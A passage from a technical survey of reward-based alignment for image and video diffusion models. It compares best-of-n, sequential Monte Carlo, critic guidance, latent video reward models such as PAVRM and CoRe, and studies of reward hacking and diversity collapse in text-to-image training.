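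Taking the highest-scoring candidate corresponds to $\beta=0$, where the plain average approximates the soft value least accurately. The rule still makes sense because the candidates' true plain values average to the value of the current latent, so the best candidate is on average at least as good as the current latent. If the estimates are exact, repeating this choice never lowers the expected reward.

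Candidates are compared only with others for the same image, so a batch of images stays varied. Sequential Monte Carlo compares particles across the whole batch, and with a small $\beta$ it often ends with near-copies of one image. Uehara and colleagues therefore recommend choosing within each image when the goal is simply a high reward. Choosing this way takes about $M$ times the computation of ordinary sampling.

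Li and colleagues tested two value estimates on Stable Diffusion 1.5. One is a network trained to predict the final reward from a noisy latent. The other scores the model's current guess at the finished image and needs no training. They gave best-of-n about the same computing time as their own method. The table shows median rewards, and for file size, numbers closer to zero mean smaller files.

| Method | Aesthetic score | File-size reward |
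| --- | --- | --- |
| One image | 5.62 | −101.4 |
| Best-of-n | 6.11 | −71.2 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 6.02 | −59.7 |
| Step-wise choice, trained value network | 5.70 | −54.3 |
| Step-wise choice, current guess | 6.14 | −51.1 |

Choosing at each step produced much smaller files than best-of-n, perhaps because file size depends on many small details that are fixed one by one during sampling. On the aesthetic score, the untrained shortcut did only slightly better than best-of-n, and the trained value network barely improved on ordinary sampling. Training a value network can therefore steer generation less effectively than using the untrained shortcut.

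*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* combines the two kinds of selection, using its value network to choose among candidates within each particle and then to resample across particles. The network scores noisy latents directly, so each extra candidate takes little compute, and the paper finds that adding candidates is more efficient than adding particles.

### Better value estimates

Scoring the current guess has the flaw already described for pixel critics, since the reward of an average image isn't the average reward. *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (2026) measured the resulting error in a model that generates DNA, using complete generations from each intermediate state to measure the true value. Estimates from the single guess were still clearly biased in the final stages of sampling, even though the guess is sharper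 by then. Averaging the reward over sampled completions was much more accurate, and the error kept falling as the number of samples rose from 5 to 50.

Such completions take a lot of compute if each needs dozens of denoising steps. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) reduces this compute by training a model to produce possible finished samples from a noisy state in a few steps. It then uses those samples to estimate the gradient of the value. The estimate still has sampling error, which adds to the error from taking finite steps.

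A trained value network avoids sampling completions, but its gradient is least accurate where the noise is strongest. *VaLoP* (2026) shows this on a two-dimensional example where the exact value is known. Its method moves the latent ahead to a less noisy state, evaluates the value network there, and carries the gradient back to the current latent, which greatly reduces the error at high noise in the example. The paper also points out that the stitched value model trains on dataset images with an empty prompt but then steers a generator that is following a real prompt. Liang and colleagues' critic doesn't have this mismatch when it steers its own actor, because it trained on that actor's latents and prompts.

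Diffusion Tree Sampling (2025) treats denoising as a tree in which every node is a noisy state with its own value estimate. It does this because common value estimates are unreliable early in denoising. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) applies the method to crystal structures for the same reason.

Other methods keep the usual estimates but reduce the computation needed for the gradient, which normally passes back through the whole generator at every step. *RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) stops the gradient at the attention scores inside one block of the network and adjusts those scores instead of the latent. On two FLUX.2-klein models, with PickScore and an aesthetic score as rewards, it reached the highest target reward in every setting and took 30% to 65% less time than the gradient-based and candidate-based methods in the comparison.

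### How critic guidance compares with selection

In May 2026, Liang and colleagues compared four ways of steering their own trained models, with HPSv2.1 as the reward: best-of-$n$, sequential Monte Carlo, critic guidance for a single image, and critic guidance for $n$ images, keeping the best. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one guided image scored higher than the best of $n$ unguided ones. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one guided image scored lower than best-of-$n$ but clearly higher than the unsteered model and sequential Monte Carlo. Combining guidance with best-of-$n$ gave the highest score on both models. Guidance also did better than best-of-$n$ in further tests with CLIP and PickScore.

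The unsteered models in this comparison had already gone through reward training, so guidance added to the effect of that training. The experiment doesn't show that a critic could replace training, or how well the critic would steer the original model, which produces different latents from those in the critic's recent training data. Reward training may also have put best-of-n at a disadvantage, because it usually makes a model's images more uniform, which leaves less to choose from.

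Liang and colleagues count a guided image as one sample and credit guidance with an $n$-fold advantage in computation over best-of-n. But each guided step runs the actor once and then runs a critic of about the same size forwards and backwards. If the backward pass to the latent takes about as much computation as a forward pass, a guided image takes roughly as much as three ordinary ones, and the advantage is closer to $n/3$. Guidance also requires keeping a second large network in memory. The combined method takes about as much computation as $3n$ ordinary images, so it would be fairer to compare it with the best of $3n$. Guidance from a latent critic should still take less computation than following the gradient of a pixel-based reward model, since it needs neither the decoder nor a backward pass through the actor. In Singhal and colleagues' tests, following ImageReward's gradient took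 20 seconds per image, more than eight times as long as ordinary sampling.

The sequential Monte Carlo baseline also looks weak. It did worse than best-of-n on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, whereas Singhal and colleagues' version beat best-of-four on all four models they tried. Liang and colleagues describe resampling at every denoising step, with weights based only on the current score. These weights don't multiply to $e^{R/\beta}$ over a trajectory, because they count a high score again at each step. This favours particles that score well early and quickly fills the batch with copies of them. If they ran their samplers in the usual deterministic form, the copies would stay identical.

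Guidance did relatively worse on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the update rule is questionable because its strength is constant, than on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the rule matches the theory at every timestep. This may be a coincidence, since the models differ in many other ways. An easy test would be to repeat the Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium experiment with the factor $t/(1-t)$, capped near pure noise.

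### Following the critic's errors

The critic is only a baseline during training, so its errors add noise but no bias. Steering, however, applies the critic's gradient directly to the latent, with no real reward to correct it along the way.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee an accurate gradient either. If the critic's error as a function of a single latent entry $x$ is $0.001\sin(1000x)$, its prediction is never off by more than 0.001, but its slope is off by as much as 1. The critic's training loss penalizes only errors in value. A latent also has tens of thousands of entries, and the actor's samples cover only a small part of that space. In directions the samples don't cover, training does little to constrain the critic's slope. Strong guidance moves the latent along these directions whenever the critic predicts a gain. Ho and Salimans noted this resemblance to adversarial attacks in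 classifier guidance.

Singhal and colleagues' measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are consistent with this concern, although their gradients came from ImageReward itself rather than from a latent critic.

| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | HPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One image | 0.187 | 0.448 | 0.245 |
| One image with reward gradient | 0.668 | 0.45 | 0.245 |
| Best of four | 0.737 | 0.524 | 0.265 |

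Gradient steering raised ImageReward almost as much as best-of-four did, but it hardly changed GenEval or the human preference score, so much of the gain was apparently specific to ImageReward. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) likewise lists reward hacking among the risks of steering with an explicit reward.

Selection is safer than gradient guidance because every candidate comes from the model. Best-of-n can make an image at most $n$ times as likely. Choosing among 20 candidates at each of 50 steps can make a whole trajectory up to $20^{50}$, or about $10^{65}$, times as likely. Gradient guidance has no fixed limit. With a random sampler, it moves the mean of a step by $\eta\,\sigma_t^2 g_t$, and the KL divergence from the original step is $\eta^2\sigma_t^2\|g_t\|^2/2$, so doubling the guidance strength $\eta$ quadruples the divergence.

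*Actor-Critic without Actor* (Ki, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) removes the diffusion model and generates actions from noise using only the critic's gradient, in simulated control tasks. This can work when an action consists of a few numbers, because almost any combination of them is a possible action. An image generator needs the pretrained score to keep its output plausible, since very few combinations of latent entries produce a recognizable picture. The score has less influence as $\eta$ increases.

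Checking guided images against the real reward catches some of the critic's mistakes. This is probably part of why guidance and best-of-n work well together: guidance produces better candidates on average, and selection discards those that only the critic rated highly. Sequential Monte Carlo can also use guided steps as proposals. Its weights then include each step's probability under the original model divided by its probability under guidance, so a particle loses weight if the critic pushed it toward a step that the original model makes unlikely. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Singhal and colleagues' combination of sequential Monte Carlo and guidance scored 1.290 on ImageReward and 0.56 on GenEval, compared with 0.898 and 0.54 without gradients, but each run took 55 seconds.

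Neither check helps if the reward is wrong. Liang and colleagues use HPSv2.1 for both selection and evaluation, so an image that exploits a flaw in that reward model would pass the selection and raise the reported score.

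## Rewarding video models during denoising

Critic guidance follows the gradient of a predicted reward while the generator's weights stay fixed. The same gradient can also train the generator, and several groups have done this for video, where ordinary reward training takes a lot of computing resources. Their scoring networks, like Liang and colleagues' critic, take noisy latents as input, but most stay fixed while the generator trains. As of November 2026, no one seems to have published a PPO-style critic for a video model, and one group argues that it would require too many computing resources.

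### Why finished frames are hard to learn from

*Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (Mi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that generating a single 720P clip with Wan2.1, a large open video model, took about 30 minutes on one GPU. A method that scores only finished clips has to wait for all the denoising steps and then decode every frame.

ReFL passes the gradient back through both the reward model and the decoder, so it has to keep the decoder's intermediate results in memory. Mi and colleagues ran out of memory with 81 frames. An existing workaround decodes only the first frame and scores it with PickScore, but a single frame can show a deformed face and not a jerky walk. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) uses the whole clip, asks a frozen vision-language model questions about it, and passes the gradient of the answers back through the decoder and the last few denoising steps.

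Mi and colleagues argue that training only the last denoising steps is too late, because the earlier steps determine the scene's structure and motion. Pixel-based reward models don't work well on those earlier steps. Mi and colleagues took latents from many points in denoising, predicted the finished clip directly from each, decoded the predictions and scored them with VideoAlign, a reward model built on a vision-language model. The average score fluctuated strongly with the noise level and, at high noise, was far from the clean clips' score.

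### PAVRM: a reward model for noisy video

Mi and colleagues first tested whether motion quality can be predicted from a video generator's own features. They froze Wan2.1, averaged its features over each clip, and trained a small network to classify clips as good or bad. The network was right 78.8% of the time with features from either layer 8 or layer 40. VideoAlign matched this accuracy without training on these labels, but its cut-off between good and bad was chosen to suit the test clips.

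Training the generator's layers too, at random timesteps, raised accuracy to 85.46% in the best noise range, with $t$ between 0.6 and 0.8. The average over all noise levels was 83.37%.

Freezing the backbone may still work with a better output layer. *Through the PRISM* (2026) trains only a query-based head on a frozen video generator and reports much higher accuracy than pixel-based reward models under heavy noise. The head's scores let best-of-n sampling drop weak candidates after a few denoising steps.

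The final model of Mi and colleagues, PAVRM (process-aware video reward model), uses the first eight of Wan2.1's 40 transformer blocks. A learned query vector takes an attention-weighted average over all positions and frames, as in Liang and colleagues' critic. PAVRM adds the query vector to this average, and a three-layer network turns the sum into a score $r$. For a clip with label $b$, which is 1 if the motion is good and 0 if it is bad, the loss is

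$$L=-b\,\log\operatorname{sigmoid}(r)-(1-b)\log\big(1-\operatorname{sigmoid}(r)\big)$$

The training program draws $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, adds that much noise to the clip's latent, and keeps the label.

PAVRM's labels come from clips that Wan2.1 generated from the first frames and captions of about 31,000 portrait videos. At 30 minutes per clip, this would take roughly 15,500 GPU-hours. Professional annotators rated each clip on physical plausibility and on whether bodies or objects were deformed. Mi and colleagues labeled clips good if they passed on both counts and bad if they failed on both, then dropped the rest, leaving 24,000. PAVRM's accuracy therefore applies to clear cases.

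The query vector may not matter much. Average accuracy was 84.18% with it and 83.37% with plain averaging, and 400 test clips are too few to distinguish the two. Using more of the generator didn't seem to help either, since accuracy was 85.51% with 16 blocks and 83.27% with all 40.

PAVRM's accuracy was 83.42% in both the noisiest and the cleanest fifth of the noise range. This is surprising, because noise destroys information about the clip. Some of the accuracy may come from the prompt and the first frame, which indicate how difficult a scene is. That would help PAVRM predict the label without showing the generator how to improve the clip. Testing PAVRM on pure noise would measure this effect, but Mi and colleagues don't report such a test.

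Unlike those of the pairwise image reward models, PAVRM's outputs have a natural scale, since $\operatorname{sigmoid}(r)$ estimates the probability that the finished clip is good. All its labelled clips also came from Wan2.1. PAVRM therefore comes close to a value function for the original generator. The match isn't exact, partly because the labelled data leaves out middling clips and partly because adding noise to a finished clip doesn't reproduce the sampler's own latents.

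### The PRFL training loop

Process reward feedback learning (PRFL) uses PAVRM to train the generator. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The generator makes an ordinary supervised update on a real video.
2. The program picks a prompt, draws fresh starting noise, and chooses a random point in the denoising process.
3. The generator denoises up to just before that point, and the program stores nothing for computing gradients.
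4. The generator takes one more step, this time with gradients.
5. PAVRM scores the resulting latent, and the program adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score.

The gradient passes through one denoising step and PAVRM's eight blocks. The decoder isn't needed, and on average the program can stop about halfway through denoising.

The last step of the rollout is $x_s=x_{s+\Delta t}-\Delta t\,v_\theta$, so the gradient of the score is

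$$\nabla_\theta\,r(x_s)=-\Delta t\,\Big(\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_s}r(x_s)$$

A small update in this direction has the same effect as training the generator to output $v_\theta-\eta\,\nabla_{x_s}r$ instead of $v_\theta$, for some small $\eta$. A sampler steered by PAVRM's gradient would use this same velocity. PRFL therefore builds critic guidance into the weights, so the trained model needs no second network to generate. *Euphonium* (2026) uses the gradient of a similar latent reward model to steer a video model's sampling.

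Liang and colleagues use their critic only as a baseline during training. In PRFL, human labels are used only to train PAVRM. The generator then follows PAVRM's gradient without any check against human judgments, so PAVRM's errors bias the generator's training.

A fixed critic can still guide a generator as it changes. Suppose PAVRM gave the exact probability that the original generator would finish a clip well from a given latent. If each step of the new generator led to a latent with a higher probability than the original's step would have, the finished clips would be better on average. But PAVRM only approximates this probability, and it learned from the original generator's clips.

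PAVRM can be less accurate on unfamiliar clips. When Mi and colleagues tested it on clips from two other generators, HunyuanVideo and Veo 3, it was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 85.6% for a version trained on such clips. Without that training, PAVRM was right only 70% of the time on the cleanest latents and 81% on the noisiest. Mi and colleagues suggest that nearly clean latents contain fine textures specific to each generator, while severe deformities remain visible under noise. Reward training also changes a generator's output, though less drastically than switching to another generator.

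### What PRFL improved

Mi and colleagues compared PRFL with supervised fine-tuning, reward-weighted regression and first-frame ReFL. They also tested PRFL with rewards applied only in the first, middle or last third of denoising. Dynamic degree is the percentage of clips with noticeable movement, and the anatomy score is the percentage of frames in which detectors find no deformed bodies. Both are automatic measures from the VBench family of video benchmarks.

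| Training of Wan2.1 (14 billion parameters, 480P) | Dynamic degree, own prompts | Dynamic degree, VBench | Anatomy, own prompts | Anatomy, VBench-2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.0 | 68.1 | 84.2 | 74.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.0 | 62.5 | 92.8 | 84.8 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 60.0 | 65.3 | 91.9 | 79.7 |
| First-frame ReFL | 38.0 | 62.5 | 91.7 | 84.9 |
| PRFL, first third only | 51.0 | 48.6 | 87.5 | 78.5 |
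| PRFL, middle third only | 51.0 | 76.4 | 89.4 | 80.9 |
| PRFL, last third only | 44.0 | 58.3 | 91.5 | 84.1 |
| PRFL, all steps | 68.0 | 76.4 | 94.7 | 89.8 |

PRFL on all steps had the best or tied-best result in every column. But much of the gain in anatomy came from supervised training on real videos, which is part of PRFL. Supervised training alone gave 8.6 of the 10.5 points gained on Mi and colleagues' prompts and 10.4 of the 15.5 points gained on VBench-2.0. The reward contributed more to movement. Dynamic degree rose from 25 to 81 on Mi and colleagues' prompts at 720P, and from 41 to 81 on VBench's image-to-video prompts at 480P.

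The results for each third of denoising only partly support Mi and colleagues' argument that the early steps matter most for motion. Rewarding the first third alone gave an average of 82.3 over all eleven measures, below the 84.8 for supervised training without reward. Rewarding the middle third alone gave the highest average of the three, 87.0. The early steps may still matter most for motion but be the hardest to train, because a value network's gradient tends to be least accurate when the noise is strongest.

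A few measures got slightly worse. At 480P, on Mi and colleagues' own prompts, motion smoothness fell from 99.20 to 99.05, and subject consistency, which measures whether the subject keeps the same appearance, fell from 97.3 to 96.3. It is easier to score high on both when little in the video moves. PAVRM rated 92% of the PRFL model's clips as good on these prompts, no higher a share than for supervised fine-tuning or first-frame ReFL. The underlying score may have risen without changing this pass-or-fail count, but it is odd that the method trained on PAVRM has no lead here.

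In the human evaluation, 30 professional participants made 2,250 comparisons of overall quality, using clips generated from 25 prompts. They preferred PRFL to each of the three other training methods. The study didn't include the untrained model, and 25 prompts is a small sample even with many participants.

PRFL took 51 seconds per training step and used 67 GB of GPU memory, while first-frame ReFL took 72 seconds and used 55 GB. PRFL needed more memory, but it trained on all 81 frames, which pixel-based ReFL couldn't do. The time saving probably comes from both stopping partway through denoising and skipping the decoder.

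### When the generator moves away from a fixed reward

*CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 in much the same way, using a frozen latent reward model and computing gradients through one denoising step. Without supervised training on real videos, the generated clips began to blur after 15 updates and collapsed within 100. Adding supervised training slowed the decline.

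| Updates | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

As the reward rose, the generated clips lost most of their movement. They also became more alike in the reward model's feature space, clustering in a high-scoring region.

PRFL increased movement with a fixed reward, and its runs weren't necessarily much shorter, since one pass over 24,000 clips in batches of 30 is 800 updates. Differences in generator size, training labels or the strength of the supervised updates could explain the contrast, but no one has tested them separately. PAVRM's labels directly penalized unnatural motion, and its training clips came from the generator it was used to train.

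CoRe (Su and colleagues' method) keeps refitting the reward model's output layers to the generator's current clips. Before each generator update, it updates these layers ten times, each time on a newly generated latent. They learn to score a good real video above both the generated clip and a poorer real video. The generator gains nothing from scoring higher than a good real video for the same prompt. Further terms keep the generator's features close to those of real videos and continue the supervised training.

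The output layers learn to score the generator's current clips below good real ones. This is the closest method to a video critic that updates as the generator changes, but it doesn't estimate value, because there is no independent reward to predict.

Refitting alone didn't prevent collapse. Without the feature term and the limit on the score, dynamic degree rose at first but fell to 17 after 450 updates, or to 19 after 750 at a lower learning rate. The full method reached 86.7 after 600 updates. With this method, too, other measures fell as movement increased: imaging quality dropped from 67.9 to 64.4 and subject consistency from 96.4 to 92.9.

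CoRe's overall VBench score was 84.92, compared with 83.96 for the original model and 84.78 for the best earlier method in the comparison. The lead over that method is doubtful, because most totals in the comparison equal four-fifths of the quality score plus one-fifth of the semantic score, and that formula would give CoRe 84.76.

In *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) keep the reward model, SURE, fixed but have it output both an average score and a variance, which estimates its uncertainty, for each noisy latent. Training then gives more weight to latents with a lower variance than others at the same timestep. On the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1, SURE had the highest overall VBench score in a comparison that included PRFL and DanceGRPO. Because the network is frozen, the variance could be too low on latents unlike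 those in the training data, where a reliable estimate of uncertainty would be most useful.

### Video training without a critic

Xue and colleagues also trained HunyuanVideo with DanceGRPO and report gains of 56% in visual quality and 181% in motion quality, as measured by VideoAlign, which also supplied the training reward. VideoAlign scores have no natural zero, so the percentages are a poor measure of how much better the clips look.

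*TeleBoost* (2026), a report on a complete training procedure for video models, makes the case against critics most directly. It calls training a value critic that stays accurate and stable as the generator changes "computationally prohibitive" for video. Its procedure starts with supervised training, continues with GRPO, and ends with direct preference optimization. Three additions to GRPO deal with weaknesses of a single score per clip:

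- ViPO spreads the advantage unevenly over the clip. A frozen vision network produces a map of important places and moments, and the update is larger there. If a hand collapses three seconds into an otherwise good clip, the update can concentrate on the hand. But a map based on visual importance doesn't necessarily identify what went wrong.
- BPGO gives less weight to prompts whose rewards look unreliable compared with earlier results.
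- Self-Paced GRPO changes the reward during training. Once nearly all clips score well on basic visual quality, the differences within a group are mostly noise, so the emphasis moves to coherence over time and then to agreement with the prompt.

ViPO addresses a problem that a critic like Liang and colleagues' would not solve, because their critic also gives a single score for the whole latent. Self-Paced GRPO addresses the problem of a reward model becoming less useful as the generator improves. Methods that drop the critic therefore still have to keep a learned scorer accurate.

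An, Kupyn and colleagues (2026), in *VGGRPO*, use GRPO to make scenes geometrically consistent. They aim to reduce the computation spent on decoding and don't argue against critics. They take a pretrained network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes and replace its first layers with a small learned connector to the video latent. The network then estimates camera positions, depth and moving objects directly from the finished latent.

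The reward has two parts. The first compares the camera's changes in velocity with its speed, for both position and rotation. A camera that moves steadily scores 1, and one that reverses direction at every frame scores 0.5. The second projects the reconstructed scene back into each frame and penalizes differences in depth, averaging over the three worst frames.

On the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2, an automatic video reward model scored the trained model's motion higher than the original's in 68% of static scenes and 66% of dynamic ones. Geometric error on static scenes fell from 0.142 to 0.093. Dynamic degree also fell, from 0.87 to 0.84, which An and colleagues attribute to less camera shake. Computing rewards from latents took 41 seconds instead of 55 and 69 GB of memory instead of 77. These savings are modest because GRPO doesn't backpropagate through the decoder, which is the main obstacle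 for ReFL.

An and colleagues also steered the original model with the reward's gradient once every 20 denoising steps. This lowered the geometric error to 0.136, a much smaller reduction than training achieved.

### A latent video reward from November 2026

In *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a latent reward model to recognize one attribute, Japanese-style animation. This separate, fairly small network takes as input the finished latent, which is an array of about 2.1 million numbers for a 480P clip. It lacks both main features of a critic because it never scores half-denoised latents and stays frozen while the generator trains.

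To choose the model's training examples, Weng and colleagues generate pairs of clips with and without the attribute in the prompt, then train more on real videos that resemble those clips. They also add real videos with similar content but without the attribute, so that the model doesn't just learn which subjects are common in anime.

They used this reward in two ways, with a cap that makes increases count for less once the score nears that of real anime. The table gives the anime score from a separate classifier, dynamic degree as a fraction, and the average of three quality scores from VideoScore2, another automatic judge.

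| Model | Training | Anime score | Dynamic degree | VideoScore2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan2.1, 14 billion | None | 59.3 | 0.212 | 3.88 |
| | Reward gradient, no cap | 69.5 | 0.120 | 3.91 |
| | Reward gradient, cap | 68.7 | 0.145 | 4.00 |
| Wan2.1, 1.3 billion | None | 61.7 | 0.120 | 3.88 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 67.2 | 0.145 | 3.95 |
| | Adapted Flow-GRPO, cap | 71.7 | 0.280 | 3.94 |

Following the reward's gradient made the larger model's clips more static, even with the cap, while neither version of GRPO reduced movement in the smaller model's clips. This fits the concern that following a reward's gradient can lead to static clips, as in Su and colleagues' fixed-reward run, but the two models differ too much for a firm comparison. Weng and colleagues used the smaller model for GRPO because generating groups of clips with the larger one would have taken too much computation.

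### Is a video critic too expensive?

That choice weakens the efficiency argument for GRPO, since even critic-free training took too many resources on the larger model. TeleBoost also objects to using a critic without measuring the resources it would need. A critic can be much smaller than the generator. PAVRM uses about a fifth of Wan2.1's transformer blocks and is about as accurate as a version that uses all of them. Scoring a latent with a critic of that size would take roughly a fifth of the computation of one pass through the generator, though training the critic would add more.

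The warm-up could be a larger obstacle. It used 57,600 images in Liang and colleagues' best GenEval run. The same number of 720P clips would take about 28,800 GPU-hours at Mi and colleagues' speed. Lower resolutions and smaller batches would reduce the compute needed. A PAVRM-like network trained on existing clips already approximates the original generator's value, so it could also serve as the starting point if its labels measure the same thing as the training reward.

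Instability is a stronger objection to PRFL than to a PPO critic. The runs that collapsed in Su and colleagues' experiments followed a scorer's gradient, as PRFL does, whereas a PPO critic's errors only add noise because the critic serves as a baseline. Pixel-based critics did worse than GRPO on images, which suggests that this noise can still waste computation.

A critic might reduce noise without requiring more clips. Wei and colleagues found critics most worthwhile when batches were small and compute was limited, as in video training. However, Liang and colleagues' critic beat GRPO only narrowly on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and they tested only images. A gain that small would matter for video only if the critic added little compute to each update. Testing this would require training the same video model with PPO and with GRPO, using the same reward and equal GPU time, including the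 critic's warm-up.

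## How image models exploit their rewards

Critics, group comparison and steering all push a model towards higher scores, whether or not the scores measure the right thing. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied the resulting failures by training one model on several rewards and tracking the scores it wasn't trained to raise.

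### One model, four rewards

Hong and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, used Janus-Pro, which is not a diffusion model. It is autoregressive, meaning that it builds a picture from a sequence of tokens, one after another, as a language model writes text. They trained it on the same prompts for about 3,000 steps with each of these rewards:

- HPS, the human preference score
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the objects in the prompt
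- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Eight scores were tracked during training, and each reward mainly raised the ones that measure something similar. With the detector or ORM as the reward, that reward rose steadily while HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA fell. With HPS as the reward, the aesthetic score rose too, but the images matched their prompts less well, and the run's scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. PickScore and two other scores that were never used as rewards didn't rise consistently in any run. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier but more moderate gains.

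The pictures changed to suit the rewards. The HPS model produced vivid backgrounds and saturated colours that looked unreal, and adding the detector didn't fix this. The detector and ORM models produced simple scenes with the required objects in the centre, where they are easy to detect. All four models also drew broken objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

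### Rewards that miss broken objects

To test whether rewards detect such faults at all, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair have the same prompt, but human judges found visible artifacts in only one. The table shows which image each reward scored higher. In the accuracy, a tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
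| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

On a sample of this size, HPS's result can't be distinguished from guessing. The aesthetic predictor gave the flawed image the higher score more often than chance would easily explain, so training on it could encourage artifacts. DeQA, the quality check in Flow-GRPO's tests, also did no better than guessing, so a good DeQA score doesn't show that the objects in a picture are intact.

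When Grounding DINO and ORM scored two images differently, they were right about three-quarters of the time, but they gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs. A warped racket can get the same reward as a straight one if the detector finds it. GRPO gives equally rewarded images equal advantages, so this reward doesn't train the model to correct the distortion.

Hong and colleagues add their own reward, ArtifactReward. It is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The model's weights stay fixed, but an automatic procedure improves the question by finding images the model misjudges with the current wording, generating revised versions and keeping the best. The final question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to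 ignore deliberate artistic styles. The procedure used only about 200 labelled images. The 80% accuracy on test pairs may be optimistic, because they don't state that those pairs were separate from the labelled images.

Hong and colleagues then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added. The table shows results for the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge, such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival". GPT-4o scores the images.

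| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.507 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.560 | 0.510 |
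| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. It lowered the aesthetic score only where HPS was part of the reward, which suggests that some of the aesthetic gain from HPS came from exaggerated colour.

These results don't fit the definition of reward hacking very well, since every reward also improved realism over the untrained model. The 7-billion-parameter model is a clearer case, because training it on HPS raised aesthetic quality from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. The smaller model may have started so weak that almost any reward improved it.

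It's also unclear how much training contributed to the broken objects. On EvalAlign, another benchmark with an AI judge, the smaller model scored 0.764 for faithfulness before training and between 0.756 and 0.784 after training on the four rewards. Training on these rewards seems to have preserved an existing weakness more than it worsened it. Adding ArtifactReward raised the scores to between 0.876 and 0.930.

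### What also happens in diffusion models

Janus-Pro doesn't denoise, so its failures need to be confirmed separately in diffusion models, and some have been. Training FLUX on HPSv2.1 alone made its pictures oily, and Liang and colleagues' GenEval model produced simplified scenes even though it had a critic. The evidence for distorted objects is weaker. Fan and colleagues saw unnatural shapes when they trained on one prompt without a KL penalty, but they didn't count them before and after training.

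In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured losses on a broader set of scores. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with several methods, stopped each run when that score was close to 6.0, and compared the models on 12 other measures. Without a similar stopping point, a method that learns faster could look worse only because it had raised the aesthetic score further.

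The table gives some of the results. LPIPS is the average visual distance between images, and the inception score is higher when images are both recognizable and varied. DenseReward comes from a language-model method that spreads the reward over the steps. TDPO is another earlier method, and SGPO is Yan and colleagues' method.

| Method | Aesthetic score (trained on) | ImageReward | HPS | LPIPS | Inception score |
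| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 5.51 | 0.916 | 0.280 | 0.646 | 30.3 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.897 | 0.266 | 0.601 | 26.2 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 0.793 | 0.271 | 0.643 | 28.2 |
| DenseReward | 6.01 | 0.723 | 0.273 | 0.548 | 27.9 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 0.676 | 0.261 | 0.517 | 26.0 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 0.998 | 0.278 | 0.653 | 29.8 |

The four older methods lowered all four other measures shown. So the narrow gains Hong and colleagues found in an autoregressive model also occur in diffusion training.

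### Why the images become alike

Two of those measures, LPIPS and the inception score, reflect variety. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes diversity collapse, the loss of variety, from semantic collapse, in which the content becomes unrecognizable.

Diversity collapse follows from the training objective. Suppose a prompt has two possible images, with rewards of 0.80 and 0.81, and the model makes the better one with probability $p$. The expected reward is $0.80+0.01\,p$, which is highest at $p=1$, so the best policy is to make the same image every time, however small the difference in reward. The title of *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) refers to this kind of distribution, which has all its probability at one point. A KL penalty changes the optimum. If the original model made both images equally often and the penalty has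 a weight of 0.1, the best policy makes the better image only 52% of the time.

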